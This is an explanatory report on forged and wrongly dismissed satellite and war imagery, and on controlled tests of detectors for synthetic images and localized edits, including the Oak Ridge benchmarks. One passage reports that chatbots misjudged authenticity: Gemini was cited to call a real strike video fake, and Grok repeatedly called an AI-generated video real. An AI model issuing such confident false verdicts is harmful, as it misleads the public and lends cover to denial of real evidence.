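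The dispute over Adampur continued after the picture was discredited. India released a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi speaking at the base in front of intact S-400 launch tubes. Supporters of the Pakistani army replied that the army had claimed to hit only the battery's radars. Pakistan's government offered no visual evidence of a radar strike either, and the satellite images at its military briefing on May 12 showed no damage.

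Several other misleading pictures from this conflict were unedited. The Indian broadcaster NDTV (2025) collected Symon's findings. A picture said to show a fighter damaged by Pakistan at Adampur was taken in March 2025, before the fighting. It showed a different type of aircraft undergoing maintenance beside soot from engine tests. Dark patches at Bhuj, presented as a destroyed S-400 radar, were probably oil stains in a vehicle yard, photographed in February. At Naliya, the supposedly scorched ground around the runway was the shadow of a cloud.

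NDTV's article is openly partisan. It concludes that no Indian site on the list suffered real damage, which is a stronger claim than Symon made. Symon found only vehicle tracks in a Chinese company's image of the alleged strike area at Adampur, but called the result "inconclusive".

An Indian account posted a very sharp picture of a bombed hangar at Bholari, a Pakistani air base. Pham traced it to a Reddit user who said AI had enhanced a satellite image. The original image, from the American company Maxar, does show a damaged roof. The enhanced version omits a low wall and adds roof strips that run in different directions on the two sides of the building. The user may only have wanted a clearer picture, but the software added detail that the satellite had not recorded.

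### The satellite images of Bucha

People can also mistakenly reject genuine images as fake. Russian forces occupied Bucha, a town near Kyiv, in March 2022 and left around March 30. In the following days, Ukrainian soldiers and journalists found the bodies of civilians along Yablunska Street, some with their hands tied. Russia's Defense Ministry called footage of the bodies a hoax and suggested that they had appeared only after its troops withdrew.

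The New York Times (2022) tested that claim with satellite images from Maxar. Dark objects about the size of a human body appeared on the street between March 9 and March 11, exactly where a local council member filmed bodies on April 2. At least 11 of the bodies in the video had been there since March 11, when Russia held the town. AFP reporters had also photographed the street, and AFP's *Satellite images show bodies in Bucha for weeks, rebutting Moscow claim* matched several of the bodies to a Maxar image from March 19.

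The satellite images alone could not have established this. At 30 to 50 cm per pixel, an adult lying in the road is only three to six pixels long, too few to recognize as a person. Footage from the ground identified the bodies, and the satellite images showed when they had appeared.

Russian officials and their supporters then disputed the satellite images. The Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Maxar was close to the Pentagon and that its images carried no dates. WarOnFakes, a pro-Russian site that Russian embassies promoted, objected more specifically that Maxar's archive held no image of Bucha from March 19 and that the shadows did not fit the stated time. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Disinformation & Denial* answered both of the site's objections.

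The archive did hold the image. WarOnFakes had searched with a filter that excluded pictures taken at steep slants, and the March 19 image appeared once the centre changed the setting. An independent reseller, Apollo Mapping, listed it too, with a collection time of 09:08:31 UTC.

The objection about shadows came from a time zone mistake. Rybar, the Telegram channel that raised it, had compared the shadows with those expected at 9:00 local time, but 09:08 UTC was 11:08 in Bucha. The centre measured the shadows and found that the sun was at 161 degrees, slightly east of due south, which matches its position at 11:08 that day. At 9:00 local time it would have been about 35 degrees farther east. The match answers the objection, but it does not prove the exact day, because the sun's direction at a given hour changes little from one day to the next.

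The centre also obtained an image that a second company, Planet, took on March 21. It shows marks in the same positions as the bodies in Maxar's picture. This is the best answer to Peskov's complaint about Maxar and the Pentagon, although Planet is also American, so someone who distrusts American companies could reject both images.

Social media users also disputed the ground footage, saying that a corpse in one video moved its hand. DW's *Fact check* (2022) found that the "hand" was a raindrop sliding across the windshield of the car carrying the camera.

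### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty party gets when people know images can be faked. Someone caught on camera can call the evidence false, and that sounds more plausible the more fakes the public has seen. The Federation of American Scientists raised this worry about Google Earth's short-lived image generator.

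During the Iran war, some people dismissed real photographs as fake, according to *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026). One photograph showed the burial site for victims of the bombing of a girls' school in Minab. Iran's embassy in Austria had made it easier to dismiss by posting an AI-generated picture of a child's bloody backpack to illustrate the same bombing. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organization Witness told Tuquero that exposing such fakes had helped people who denied that the attack took place. Tuquero also reports that an X account accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-generated picture of crowds in Tehran, but a photojournalist had taken it.

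Governments also dismiss footage as AI-generated. On September 2, 2025, the United States destroyed a speedboat that had left Venezuela, and President Trump shared a video of the strike. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said the video was probably made with AI and, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, quoted Google's Gemini chatbot as support. A Reuters report reproduced by Airwars said that an initial check with a manipulation detector had found no sign of tampering. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian later reported that local journalists had then spoken to relatives and neighbors, who confirmed that 11 men had died. The interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, had also called the footage apparently AI-generated, but the following week, according to Baird Maritime's *Targets of US boat strike were not from narco-terrorist gang*, he accused the Americans of having "openly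 confessed to killing 11 people".

This case fits the definition badly, because the government calling the video fake was not the one that had carried out the strike. But it does show how easy it is to make a denial, since Ñáñez relied only on a chatbot's assessment. Chatbots are unreliable for checking whether a video is real. BBC Verify saw X's chatbot, Grok, repeatedly describe an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv as real.

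Whether denials work is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which presented more than 15,000 American adults with written or video reports of real misconduct by politicians. Politicians who falsely called a written report misinformation kept more support than those who apologized or stayed silent, but the tactic largely failed against video. The experiments did not cover satellite images, and it isn't obvious which result would apply to them, because they are visual evidence but most viewers depend on an expert to interpret them.

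Bucha shows that people can deny real evidence without claiming that AI made it. In April 2022, few people had access to a good image generator, and Russia's supporters made claims about actors, missing dates and shadows instead. These claims took moments to post, but answering them required archive searches, a calculation of the sun's position and an image from a second supplier.

### Who made the fakes, and how

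| Image | Kind of falsehood | Who published it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar "in Qatar" | AI-altered image, misattributed to another country | State-linked newspaper | Original in Google Earth, parked vehicles, watermark |
| Ras Laffan refinery | Local edit under a stolen company name | Impostor account | Repeated smoke, the company's warning |
| Base in Kuwait | Probably synthetic | Social media users | Layout, watermark |
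| Craters at Jammu and Adampur | Local edits | Pro-Pakistan accounts | Later satellite images |
| Fighter at Adampur, stains at Bhuj | Misattributed images with false captions | Unclear | Earlier dates, routine explanations |
| Ground at Naliya | Genuine image with a false caption | Unclear | Cloud shadow |
| Hangar at Bholari | AI enhancement of a real image | Indian account | Original on Reddit, Maxar image |

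Most of these forgers altered a real picture rather than inventing a whole scene. Starting with a real picture gives the fake a believable layout, but it also means that someone may find the original. The radar and hangar pictures fall between a local edit and a synthetic image, because a generator given a real picture may redraw all of it, including parts the user wanted to keep.

The table contains little information about who ordered the fakes. The Tehran Times published one, but it is not known whether its staff made it. Money motivated some of the others. X's head of product said that 99% of the accounts spreading AI-generated war videos were trying to earn payments from the platform, though X doesn't publish figures that would let outsiders check this. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher, told BBC Verify that X might pay $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. At that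 rate, a single fake with a million views earns very little, so anyone doing it for money has more reason to post many fakes quickly than to make each one carefully.

### The fakes nobody caught

The table lists only fakes that someone exposed, so it cannot show how common fakes are or how often they succeed. It does show that people make them, which methods they have used and which checks have worked at least once. The count of 110 fakes in two weeks is a minimum because it excludes fakes that nobody detected.

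The methods used to find fakes also distort the sample. SynthID identifies pictures made with Google's tools, but not those made with an open model on someone's own computer, which carry no such mark. Searching Google Earth won't reveal the source of a fake if the forger started from a purchased, unpublished image. Fact-checkers also concentrate on widely seen pictures. Full Fact checked the Kuwait picture as part of a program for reviewing suspect Facebook posts, which would never cover a forged file sent privately to a government. Some collections are also selective by design. NDTV listed only false claims that favored Pakistan, while Pham found fakes from both sides.

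Most of the known examples were crude. Brady Africk, an open-source researcher, told AFP that many manipulated satellite images have odd angles, blurred details and features that don't exist on the ground. Their makers needed to convince people scrolling on their phones, and suppliers' wartime limits on new images made the fakes harder to check. These cases therefore don't show how trained analysts would perform against a full image product that a state had prepared to deceive them. More careful fakes may be discovered only by chance, as the doctored picture of Volkel Air Base was when a researcher bought it.

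## Controlled tests of software that detects wholly synthetic images

Fact-checkers can list only the fakes they find, so researchers make their own fakes, mix them with genuine images and run detectors on the mixture. Because they know which images are fake, they can count both the fakes a detector misses and the genuine images it wrongly flags. Most detectors look for statistical traces that an image generator leaves by accident, unlike a deliberate watermark.

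### How generators draw a scene

The older kind of generator is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The first produces images, and the second classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the first to cause more classification errors and the second to make fewer. After training, a forger needs only the first network to produce images.

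A variant called CycleGAN turns one kind of picture into another, such as a street map into a satellite image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Geo-DefakeHop* that it doesn't need matched pairs of maps and images for training. One network turns maps into satellite images, a second turns them back, and training penalizes any difference between the original map and the reconstructed one. This encourages the first network to keep roads and buildings in place while it invents their appearance.

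GANs reproduce gradual changes in brightness well, such as the shading across a field, but do worse with rapid changes from pixel to pixel (high-frequency detail), such as those at roof edges and in foliage. They also build a picture by enlarging a small grid several times with the same small filters, which can leave a faint repeating pattern. People rarely notice the pattern, but software can find it by separating the image into its frequencies.

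Most recent generators use diffusion or a closely related method called flow matching. *TerraDiT* (Sastry, Cher and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for satellite images. During training, software mixes a real image *x* with random noise *ε* according to *x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε*, where the weights *α_t* and *σ_t* change with a time *t*. In the simplest version, *α_t = t* and *σ_t = 1 − t*, so the mixture is pure noise at time 0 and the real image at time 1. The network takes the mixture and predicts the direction from noise to image, *x − ε*. If a value is 200 in the image and 40 in the noise, the halfway mixture is 120 and the correct prediction is +160.

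To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and follows the network's predictions over a series of steps, 28 for TerraDiT. It works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The user can describe the whole scene in words or place points on a blank canvas and label each one, for example "small building". Two points were enough to produce a continuous canal. Sastry and colleagues trained the model on 2 million images with pixels about 1 m across. It makes an image in about 0.14 seconds.

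Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *SFNet* that diffusion models have seriously undermined detectors that look for the frequency traces of GANs. These traces also differ from one GAN to the next, and an investigator usually doesn't know which model a forger used.

### The Washington study and its successors

A team led by University of Washington geographer Bo Zhao created the first public collection of fake satellite images. The university's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) shows a Tacoma neighborhood that the team redrew with CycleGAN in the style of two other cities. The Seattle version has low buildings and greenery, while the Beijing version has taller buildings that cast dark shadows. Both keep Tacoma's road network, so comparing the street layout with a map would not expose them.

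The team made 4,032 fakes, added 4,032 genuine images from Google Earth, and measured 26 features of each image, including its colors, edges, texture and frequencies. They then used a standard classification program to separate the two groups based on these features. According to Defense One's *A Better Way to Spot Deep-Faked Satellite Images*, the program caught 94% of the fakes, but its "overall reliability" was only 73% because it also flagged genuine images. Defense One doesn't define that figure. If half the test images were fake, the program flagged about half of the genuine ones if 73% was the share of all answers that were right, or about a third if it was the share of flags that were right.

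Neural networks soon did much better on the same images. In *Evaluation of Pre-Trained CNN Models for Geographic Fake Image Detection*, Fezza, Ouis and colleagues (2022) retrained ResNet-50, a widely used network for recognizing objects in photographs. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged images that are actually fake, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. ResNet-50 scored 0.990, against 0.850 for their rerun of the 26-feature method. Chen and colleagues got a perfect score with Geo-DefakeHop, a much smaller program that mainly analyzes high-frequency detail.

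ResNet-50's F1 score fell to about 0.80 when Fezza and colleagues added even a little random noise to the test images, although JPEG compression hardly affected it. Geo-DefakeHop seemed much more robust, scoring 0.96 under heavy noise, but Chen and colleagues had trained it on images with the same noise. Fezza and colleagues added noise only to the test images, which is closer to a real investigation, because an investigator wouldn't know how a forger had altered the file.

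### How researchers train and score a detector

To build a detector, researchers collect images labeled real or fake and divide them into training, validation, and test groups. Software adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels in the training group. Researchers use the validation group to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and they keep the test group back for the final score. The test images are new to the detector, but they often come from the same generators and photo collections as the training images. When they do, a high score shows only that the detector can recognize real and fake images from those sources.

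*Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) compared how well ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer detect wholly synthetic images, using about 138,000 images. A convolutional network applies small filters to neighboring pixels and combines the results into larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others, so it can detect a road that leads nowhere or storage tanks spaced too evenly across a whole site. The transformer classified 95.11% of the test images correctly, compared with 87.02% for the convolutional network.

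That gap is weak evidence about which design is better. Yerzhanuly kept both networks' existing image features and trained only new final layers, so the comparison depends on how useful those features were. The training and test images also came from the same two collections, the Washington one (usually called FSI) and DM-AER, both of which contain GAN-made fakes. In *RSFAKE-1M*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on each collection separately, and each network scored 100% on its own collection. On the other collection, the network trained on DM-AER scored 51.67%, about the same as guessing, and the one trained on FSI scored 13.12%.

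A score far below 50% looks as if the detector had its answers backward, but the reason is simpler. Only about 10.7% of the images in DM-AER are genuine, so a detector that calls everything real gets about 10.7% right. Geo-DefakeHop, trained on FSI, scored 10.66% there, which suggests it was calling nearly everything real. Balanced accuracy removes this distortion. It is the average of two figures, the share of genuine images a detector gets right and the share of fakes it gets right:

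*balanced accuracy = (accuracy on real images + accuracy on fakes) / 2*

A detector that calls everything real scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 whatever the mixture. So does one that calls everything fake.

Tan and colleagues also built a much larger collection, RSFAKE-1M, with 500,000 genuine images and 500,000 fakes from ten diffusion models. Some models generated images from a written description, others from a map, an outline or a real picture with a missing square. None of the existing detectors they tested classified more than 61.16% of the collection correctly. Geo-DefakeHop, which had a perfect score on FSI, classified 52.8% correctly.

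A ResNet-50 trained on RSFAKE-1M itself scored 99.88%, but that result depended on training with fakes from all ten generators. Tan and colleagues trained another on fakes from just one, a version of GeoSynth that generates images from text. It scored 99.99% on fakes from that version and 99.68% on those from a second version, but 53.59% on those from a third and about 50% on those from the other seven generators. Training only on RSPaint, which fills gaps in real images, worked best. That detector scored about 97% or more on seven of the other generators, but only 57% and 68% on the two versions of DiffusionSat.

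All the genuine images in RSFAKE-1M come from a single collection, fMoW, so a detector can score well by recognizing the look of fMoW pictures without finding any trace of a generator. The test can't reveal this shortcut because its genuine images also come from fMoW.

### The Oak Ridge dataset

Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States set out to measure this problem in *GDD*. Their public Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset has only 18,410 images, but they come from six collections of genuine images and eight generators. Some are local edits for testing software that marks altered pixels. The researchers kept three of the collections and three of the generators out of training.

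| Group | Genuine images | Source of genuine images | Fakes | Source of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 | fMoW, Million-AID, xBD | 5,000 | DiffusionSat, NeDS, R3GAN and two Flux 2 models |
| In-domain test | 750 | Same as training | 750 | Same as training |
| Cross-generator test | 1,000 | Same as training | 1,000 | RSPaint, GeoSynth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| Cross-domain test | 1,000 | DOTA, INRIA, OrbitalNet | 1,000 | RSPaint, GeoSynth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |

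The tests covered five detectors, all built on the features of a large general-purpose vision model. UnivFD adds a simple classifier to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. AIDE and Co-SPY combine CLIP's features with finer traces such as texture and frequency. SimLBR and DINOv3-sup use a newer model, DINOv3. DINOv3-sup, the simplest of the five, adds a single trained layer to it, while SimLBR is trained to draw a tighter boundary around the genuine images.

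The first experiment trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on others. AIDE, trained on RSFAKE-1M, had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on that dataset, 0.68 on the Oak Ridge images and 0.52 on FSI. It did poorly on FSI because it had trained on diffusion images, and fakes made by an old GAN don't have the same traces. The FSI fakes are much older and cruder, and the 26-feature program of 2021 caught most of them.

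Detectors trained on the Oak Ridge images did better on other datasets than those trained on RSFAKE-1M, even though RSFAKE-1M is more than fifty times larger. Their balanced accuracy, averaged over the five detectors and the three other datasets, was 0.71, compared with 0.63. The variety of the Oak Ridge images probably explains much of this difference, but the comparison somewhat favors Oak Ridge. Its training set includes genuine images from fMoW and Million-AID, which also supply the genuine images in RSFAKE-1M and DM-AER, so the detectors had already seen images from the sources used in those two tests.

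In the second experiment, the researchers trained all five detectors on the Oak Ridge training images and ran the three tests.

| Detector | In-domain | Cross-generator | Cross-domain | Genuine images right, cross-domain | Fakes caught, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Co-SPY | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
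| DINOv3-sup | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| SimLBR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

DINOv3-sup scored highest on unfamiliar sources and generators, at 0.82. It correctly identified 93% of the genuine images and 72% of the fakes. The cross-generator and cross-domain tests use the same 1,000 fakes, so any difference between their scores comes from the genuine images. Co-SPY's score fell from 0.86 to 0.69 because it misclassified nearly half of the unfamiliar genuine images as fake.

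The 72% is an average of very different results. DINOv3-sup caught 324 of 333 fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5, many of which were easy to spot because they were symmetrical about the center or had tiny buildings arranged in a grid. It caught 291 of 334 from GeoSynth, but only 101 of 333 from RSPaint, whose fakes most resemble the known cases. RSPaint redraws a real picture with a change in one area, which is close to what someone apparently did with the Google Earth picture of the naval base in Bahrain. Altered real pictures were also more common than invented scenes among the exposed wartime fakes.

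Google's watermark appeared in both the Bahrain and Kuwait fakes, but none of the eight generators is from Google. The Oak Ridge results therefore don't show how well the detectors would work on images made with Google's tools.

### Why a genuine image can look fake

A detector learns a boundary between the real and fake images in its training set. It cannot directly tell whether a camera took a picture, so it can misclassify one unlike either group. Images from a new sensor may differ in noise, sharpness and color from any in the training set. SimLBR is particularly vulnerable to such differences because it draws a tight boundary around familiar genuine images.

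Genuine overhead images contain flaws that look like a generator's mistakes. Qi and colleagues point out that haze and distance blur the images, and that orthorectification can distort objects locally. The regular blending of pixels during resampling could also resemble the pattern a GAN leaves.

Detectors can wrongly flag real images even when the sensor is familiar. OrbitalNet's images come from the same four satellites as those in fMoW and xBD, which the detectors had seen in training, yet DINOv3-sup flagged 40 of 333 and Co-SPY flagged 272. INRIA contains aerial images, but DINOv3-sup flagged only 2 of 334. Processing and subject matter can evidently matter more than the sensor. The OrbitalNet images most often flagged included cloudy scenes, low-contrast scenes and landscapes without buildings or trees. In DOTA, grayscale images were a common problem.

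Arndt and colleagues increased the contrast of the OrbitalNet images. False alarms fell from 100 to 81 for AIDE and from 87 to 63 for SimLBR, but rose from 40 to 44 for DINOv3-sup. They also tried a version of DINOv3 trained only on satellite images, which they expected to suit the task better. With SimLBR, that version correctly classified 95% of genuine images from familiar collections but only 45% of those from unfamiliar ones.

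Yerzhanuly's convolutional network made similar mistakes, flagging real images of deserts and cloudy ocean as synthetic. Detectors may make the same error with a real image of a data center in a desert, where a large plain roof sits on bare ground. None of these studies reports results for data centers.

### What a flag is worth

Half the images in the Oak Ridge tests were fake. The share might be far smaller among images that people submit as evidence, and a flagged image would then be more likely to be genuine than in the tests. Suppose a verification body receives 1,000 images, 10 of them synthetic, and runs a detector that performs as DINOv3-sup did on unfamiliar images.

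| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | about 7 | about 3 | 10 |
| Genuine | about 69 | about 921 | 990 |
| Total | about 76 | about 924 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 72% of the 10 fakes, or about 7, and wrongly flags 7% of the 990 genuine images, or about 69. About 7 of the 76 flags are therefore correct, or roughly 9%. Someone who treated a flag as proof of forgery would make about ten false accusations for every correct one.

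The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of the images are fake. If 500 of the 1,000 images were synthetic, the same detector would catch 360 and raise 35 false alarms, so 91% of its flags would be right. In general, a flag multiplies the odds that an image is fake by the share of fakes caught divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.72 / 0.07, or about 10. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 10 to 99, while even odds become about 10 to 1. Investigators who already have good reasons to doubt an image can therefore learn something from a flag, but they must be able to defend those reasons separately.

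A detector's confidence score can also mislead. Training on equal numbers of real and fake images in effect builds in the assumption that half of all images are fake, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a 90% chance of forgery. ESA's *Verisat.AI* describes a tool for newsrooms and analysts that gives a confidence score and a map of suspicious areas, and whose prototype reached more than 95% accuracy. Even if the tool correctly classified 95% of both real and fake images on unfamiliar material, only about 16% of the images it flagged in the batch of 1,000 would be fake.

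These results would be worse against a determined forger. If all 10 fakes came from RSPaint, DINOv3-sup would catch about 3 of them and still raise 69 false alarms. A forger can also test fakes on public detectors and submit only one that passes. At TerraDiT's speed, generating 1,000 candidates would take less than three minutes. Running several detectors on each submission has limited benefit because their mistakes overlap. For example, several of the Oak Ridge detectors flagged the same low-contrast genuine images.

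A detector can still be useful as a filter. Examining 76 flagged images by hand to find 7 fakes is much less work than examining 1,000, provided the examiners have another way to identify the fakes. They should use the filter to choose which images to examine first, since it would miss about 3 of the 10 fakes. An unflagged image has a 0.3% chance of being synthetic, down from 1%, but that reduction is too small to justify skipping other checks on an image that supports a serious accusation.

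The false-alarm rate is the figure most worth improving. For half the flags in the example to be right, it would have to fall from 7% to about 0.7%. DINOv3-sup's rate was 0.6% on INRIA but 12% on OrbitalNet, so a published average is a poor guide to the rate for any particular supplier's images. Before relying on a detector, users would need to run it on many genuine images from the same supplier, with the same processing and similar scenes, and count the false alarms.

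## Controlled tests of methods that find local edits

A forger can add a data hall to a real picture of a site, or erase one, by changing only a small part of the picture. At 0.5 m per pixel, a hall 200 m long and 60 m wide covers 48,000 pixels. A picture of the surrounding 10 km by 10 km has 400 million, so the edit changes about one pixel in 8,000. The roads, neighboring buildings and map coordinates are genuine and will match any map. A whole-image detector may also classify the picture as real, since nearly all of it is.

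A localizer marks suspicious pixels, which gives investigators a specific place to examine and compare with other pictures of the site.

### The traces an edit can leave

Copy-move leaves two areas that match almost pixel for pixel. Software can find them by cutting the picture into small overlapping blocks, describing each with a few numbers and searching for pairs with nearly identical numbers. Two real halls built from the same plans look alike, but they rarely match this closely because each has its own random noise and falls differently on the pixel grid. Very bright or smooth areas can match by chance, which was the difficulty with the white cloud in the MH17 picture.

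Splicing can leave a mismatch in compression. A patch from another JPEG keeps its old grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks. That grid can sit at any of 64 offsets from the new image's grid, so the two line up by chance only about once in 64 times. The patch may also have been rounded by a different amount, which error level analysis is meant to reveal. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) describes a more systematic test for such differences. The test works best on pictures assembled from several sources and is not meant to replace a search for duplicated patches.

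A pasted or inpainted area may also have different noise from its surroundings, or an unnatural transition along its blended edge.

Some noise is specific to one camera. No two detectors on a chip are equally sensitive, and the pattern of these small differences serves as a fingerprint. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) gives the usual model:

*Y = (1 + K) × X + Θ*

*Y* is the recorded brightness, *X* the true brightness, *K* the detector's sensitivity error and *Θ* all other noise. A detector with *K* = 0.01 records about 101 when the true brightness is 100, and about 202 when it is 200. To measure the fingerprint, an analyst takes many photographs from one phone, filters the scene out of each and combines what is left. Inserting content removes or damages the fingerprint in that area, so the analyst can find an edit by checking for the fingerprint one small window at a time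 (*SPN-CNN*, 2020).

### Why satellite images need different methods

Checking for a phone's fingerprint depends on each detector producing the same pixel in every photograph. In a line-scanning satellite, one detector produces a whole line of pixels as the satellite moves, so its error would appear as a stripe along the direction of flight. Suppliers try to remove these stripes before delivery. Orthorectification and resampling then shift and blend the pixels, so a given detector no longer has a fixed place in the picture the customer receives. Some satellites, including Planet's SkySats, take ordinary frames, but Abady and colleagues note that these frames are also heavily processed.

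The processing may leave traces shared by all images from one satellite. In *Open-Set Source Attribution for Panchromatic Satellite Imagery*, Cannas, Baireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to identify which of five satellites had taken a grayscale (panchromatic) image. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but it often confused GeoEye-1 with WorldView-3. The researchers concluded that the task was harder than identifying an ordinary camera.

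### Research from 2018 to 2022

Much of the early work came from Purdue University and the Politecnico di Milano. Researchers at the University of Siena later reviewed it with colleagues in Milan. Forged satellite images were scarce, so several of the methods were one-class models, which learn only from genuine images and flag anything unusual as suspect.

In *Satellite Image Forgery Detection and Localization Using GAN and One-Class Classifier* (2018), Yarlagadda, Güera and colleagues cut genuine images from the American Landsat satellites into 64-by-64-pixel patches. A network learned to compress each patch from 12,288 numbers to 2,048 and rebuild it. A second program learned the normal range of the compressed versions and flagged patches outside it. To test the method, the researchers pasted objects such as airplanes and clouds into other Landsat images.

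The results are given as AUC, the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen forged image higher for forgery than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The program's AUC was 0.97 for objects about 128 pixels wide and 0.80 for objects about 32 pixels wide. Landsat pixels are 30 m across, so even a 32-pixel airplane would be almost a kilometer long. The objects also came from other cameras, which probably made them easier to find.

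AUC overstates how well a method locates edits. The program's AUC for single pixels was at least 0.90 for every object size, but Abady and colleagues list only 11.7% for the same method on a stricter measure, which reflects how many of the marked pixels are really forged. Forged pixels are rare, so false marks easily outnumber correct ones. A later method scored 95.3% on the same collection after training on examples of the forgeries. But such training can make a program too specialized. Another program in Abady and colleagues' review had an AUC of 0.918 on content from GANs in its training data and 0.667 on content from a GAN it had not trained on.

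*Panchromatic Imagery Copy-paste Localization Through Data-driven Sensor Attribution*, by Cannas, Horvàth and colleagues, describes a localizer built on the satellite-identification network. It compares each patch's satellite traces with the average for the whole picture and marks the patches that differ most. Its AUC ranged from 0.927 to 0.991, depending on the satellite, though Abady and colleagues give a lower figure of 0.857. The pasted squares in the paper's test filled a sixteenth of the picture, a far larger share than one hall in a 10 km scene. The method also depends on the pasted patch coming from a different satellite than its surroundings, so it isn't suited to copy-move.

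Cannas, Bonettini and colleagues in Milan also tested radar images. For *Amplitude SAR Imagery Splicing Localization* (2022), they made 7,000 spliced images from Sentinel-1 radar products that record only the strength of the echo. When the patch came from another product and had extra processing, such as blurring or resizing, the best version of their method reached a pixel-level balanced accuracy above 0.91. When the patch came from the same product and had no extra processing, balanced accuracy was close to 0.5, the same as guessing. The researchers had expected this because the method relies on differences in processing and here there were none, so an area it leaves unmarked may still be false.

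In the panchromatic test, Splicebuster, an older tool designed for ordinary photographs, scored between 0.964 and 0.978 and beat the specialized method on two of the five satellites. Researchers in this field often say that methods designed for ordinary photographs do poorly on satellite images, and Horvath says in a Purdue thesis, *Manipulation Detection and Localization for Satellite Imagery*, that they tend to fail. That seems right for phone fingerprints but too strong for localizers in general.

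### The Oak Ridge tests

The early studies mostly used test images that the researchers had made themselves, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes a small public set that Oak Ridge National Laboratory published in August 2026 to address this. It has 30 genuine and 30 edited images. Ten of the edited images contain a random square from another picture, ten contain a pasted object such as a building or a helipad, and ten contain content that the generator RSPaint painted in. Each comes with its acquisition metadata and a mask that maps the altered pixels. The researchers placed the pasted objects by hand to make them look plausible. They recommend the set for testing software, since 60 images are too few for training, and they report no localizer scores.

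The laboratory's larger dataset of November 2026 has 2,410 edited images for localization as well as the wholly synthetic ones. Arndt and colleagues used 500 of them as the test set and scored localizers by F1, this time counting pixels:

*F1 = 2 × correct marks / (2 × correct marks + false marks + missed pixels)*

Suppose an edit covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel picture. A localizer marks 120 pixels, 80 inside the edit and 40 outside, so it misses 20. Its F1 is 160 / (160 + 40 + 20), or about 0.73. Its accuracy is 99.4%, since it mislabels only 60 of the 10,000 pixels. A localizer that marked nothing would have an accuracy of 99% but an F1 of 0.

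Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) developed TruFor, the main localizer in the tests, for ordinary photographs. One part of it was trained on 24,757 genuine photographs from 1,475 camera models. This part produces similar noise patterns for patches that share a camera model, a position in the frame and an editing history, and different patterns for patches that don't. A second part combines the noise pattern with the visible image and marks areas that don't match the rest of the image.

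Arndt and colleagues tested the released version of TruFor, then retrained it on their own images and on FLDCF, an older collection of edited satellite and aerial images. They also tested MMFusion, a localizer adapted from TruFor.

| Localizer | F1 on FLDCF | F1 on Oak Ridge images |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor, as released | 0.486 | 0.620 |
| MMFusion, as released | 0.454 | 0.578 |
| TruFor, trained on FLDCF | 0.951 | 0.266 |
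| TruFor, trained on Oak Ridge images | 0.411 | 0.795 |

After training on FLDCF, TruFor scored nearly perfectly on FLDCF but very poorly on the Oak Ridge images. Its F1 on the Oak Ridge images was about 0.27, which is what a localizer would score if it marked 100 pixels for the 100-pixel edit above and got only 27 of them right. FLDCF is a narrow collection, in which many of the edits fill randomly chosen areas and were made by programs designed to restore the original content. TruFor could score well on FLDCF by learning the patterns those programs produce.

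Training on the Oak Ridge images also failed to transfer. On each collection, the released version of TruFor, which had never been adapted to overhead images, beat the version trained on the other collection. From a few thousand satellite forgeries, the software evidently learned more about how those forgeries were made than about satellite images in general. The localization test included only familiar kinds of edit in images from familiar collections, so the 0.795 score applies only to those. For an edit by an unknown person with an unknown tool, 0.411 may be a better guide.

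F1 also doesn't measure false alarms in genuine pictures, which contain no altered pixels. A localizer that wrongly marked 0.1% of the 10 km scene would mark 400,000 pixels, more than eight times the area of the added hall. To limit such errors, TruFor gives a score for the whole picture and a second map showing where its marks are unreliable. Its developers advise ignoring the marks unless the overall score indicates a forgery, because marks in a genuine picture are only random anomalies.

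### The hardest edits to locate

The scores varied widely with the type of edit.

| Type of edit | TruFor as released | TruFor trained on Oak Ridge images |
|---|---|---|
| Random square from another picture | 0.823 | 0.867 |
| Object from another picture | 0.689 | 0.824 |
| Inpainted area pasted into the original | 0.684 | 0.890 |
| Random square from the same picture | 0.731 | 0.802 |
| Object from the same picture | 0.438 | 0.641 |
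| Inpainted picture, fully regenerated | 0.354 | 0.747 |

Copying an object within one picture remained the hardest edit to locate after training. The copy has the same sensor, lighting and general processing as its surroundings, so there is little mismatch to find. An example would be duplicating one of a site's two data halls to make a third. A dedicated search for duplicated patches might do better than TruFor, but Arndt and colleagues did not test one.

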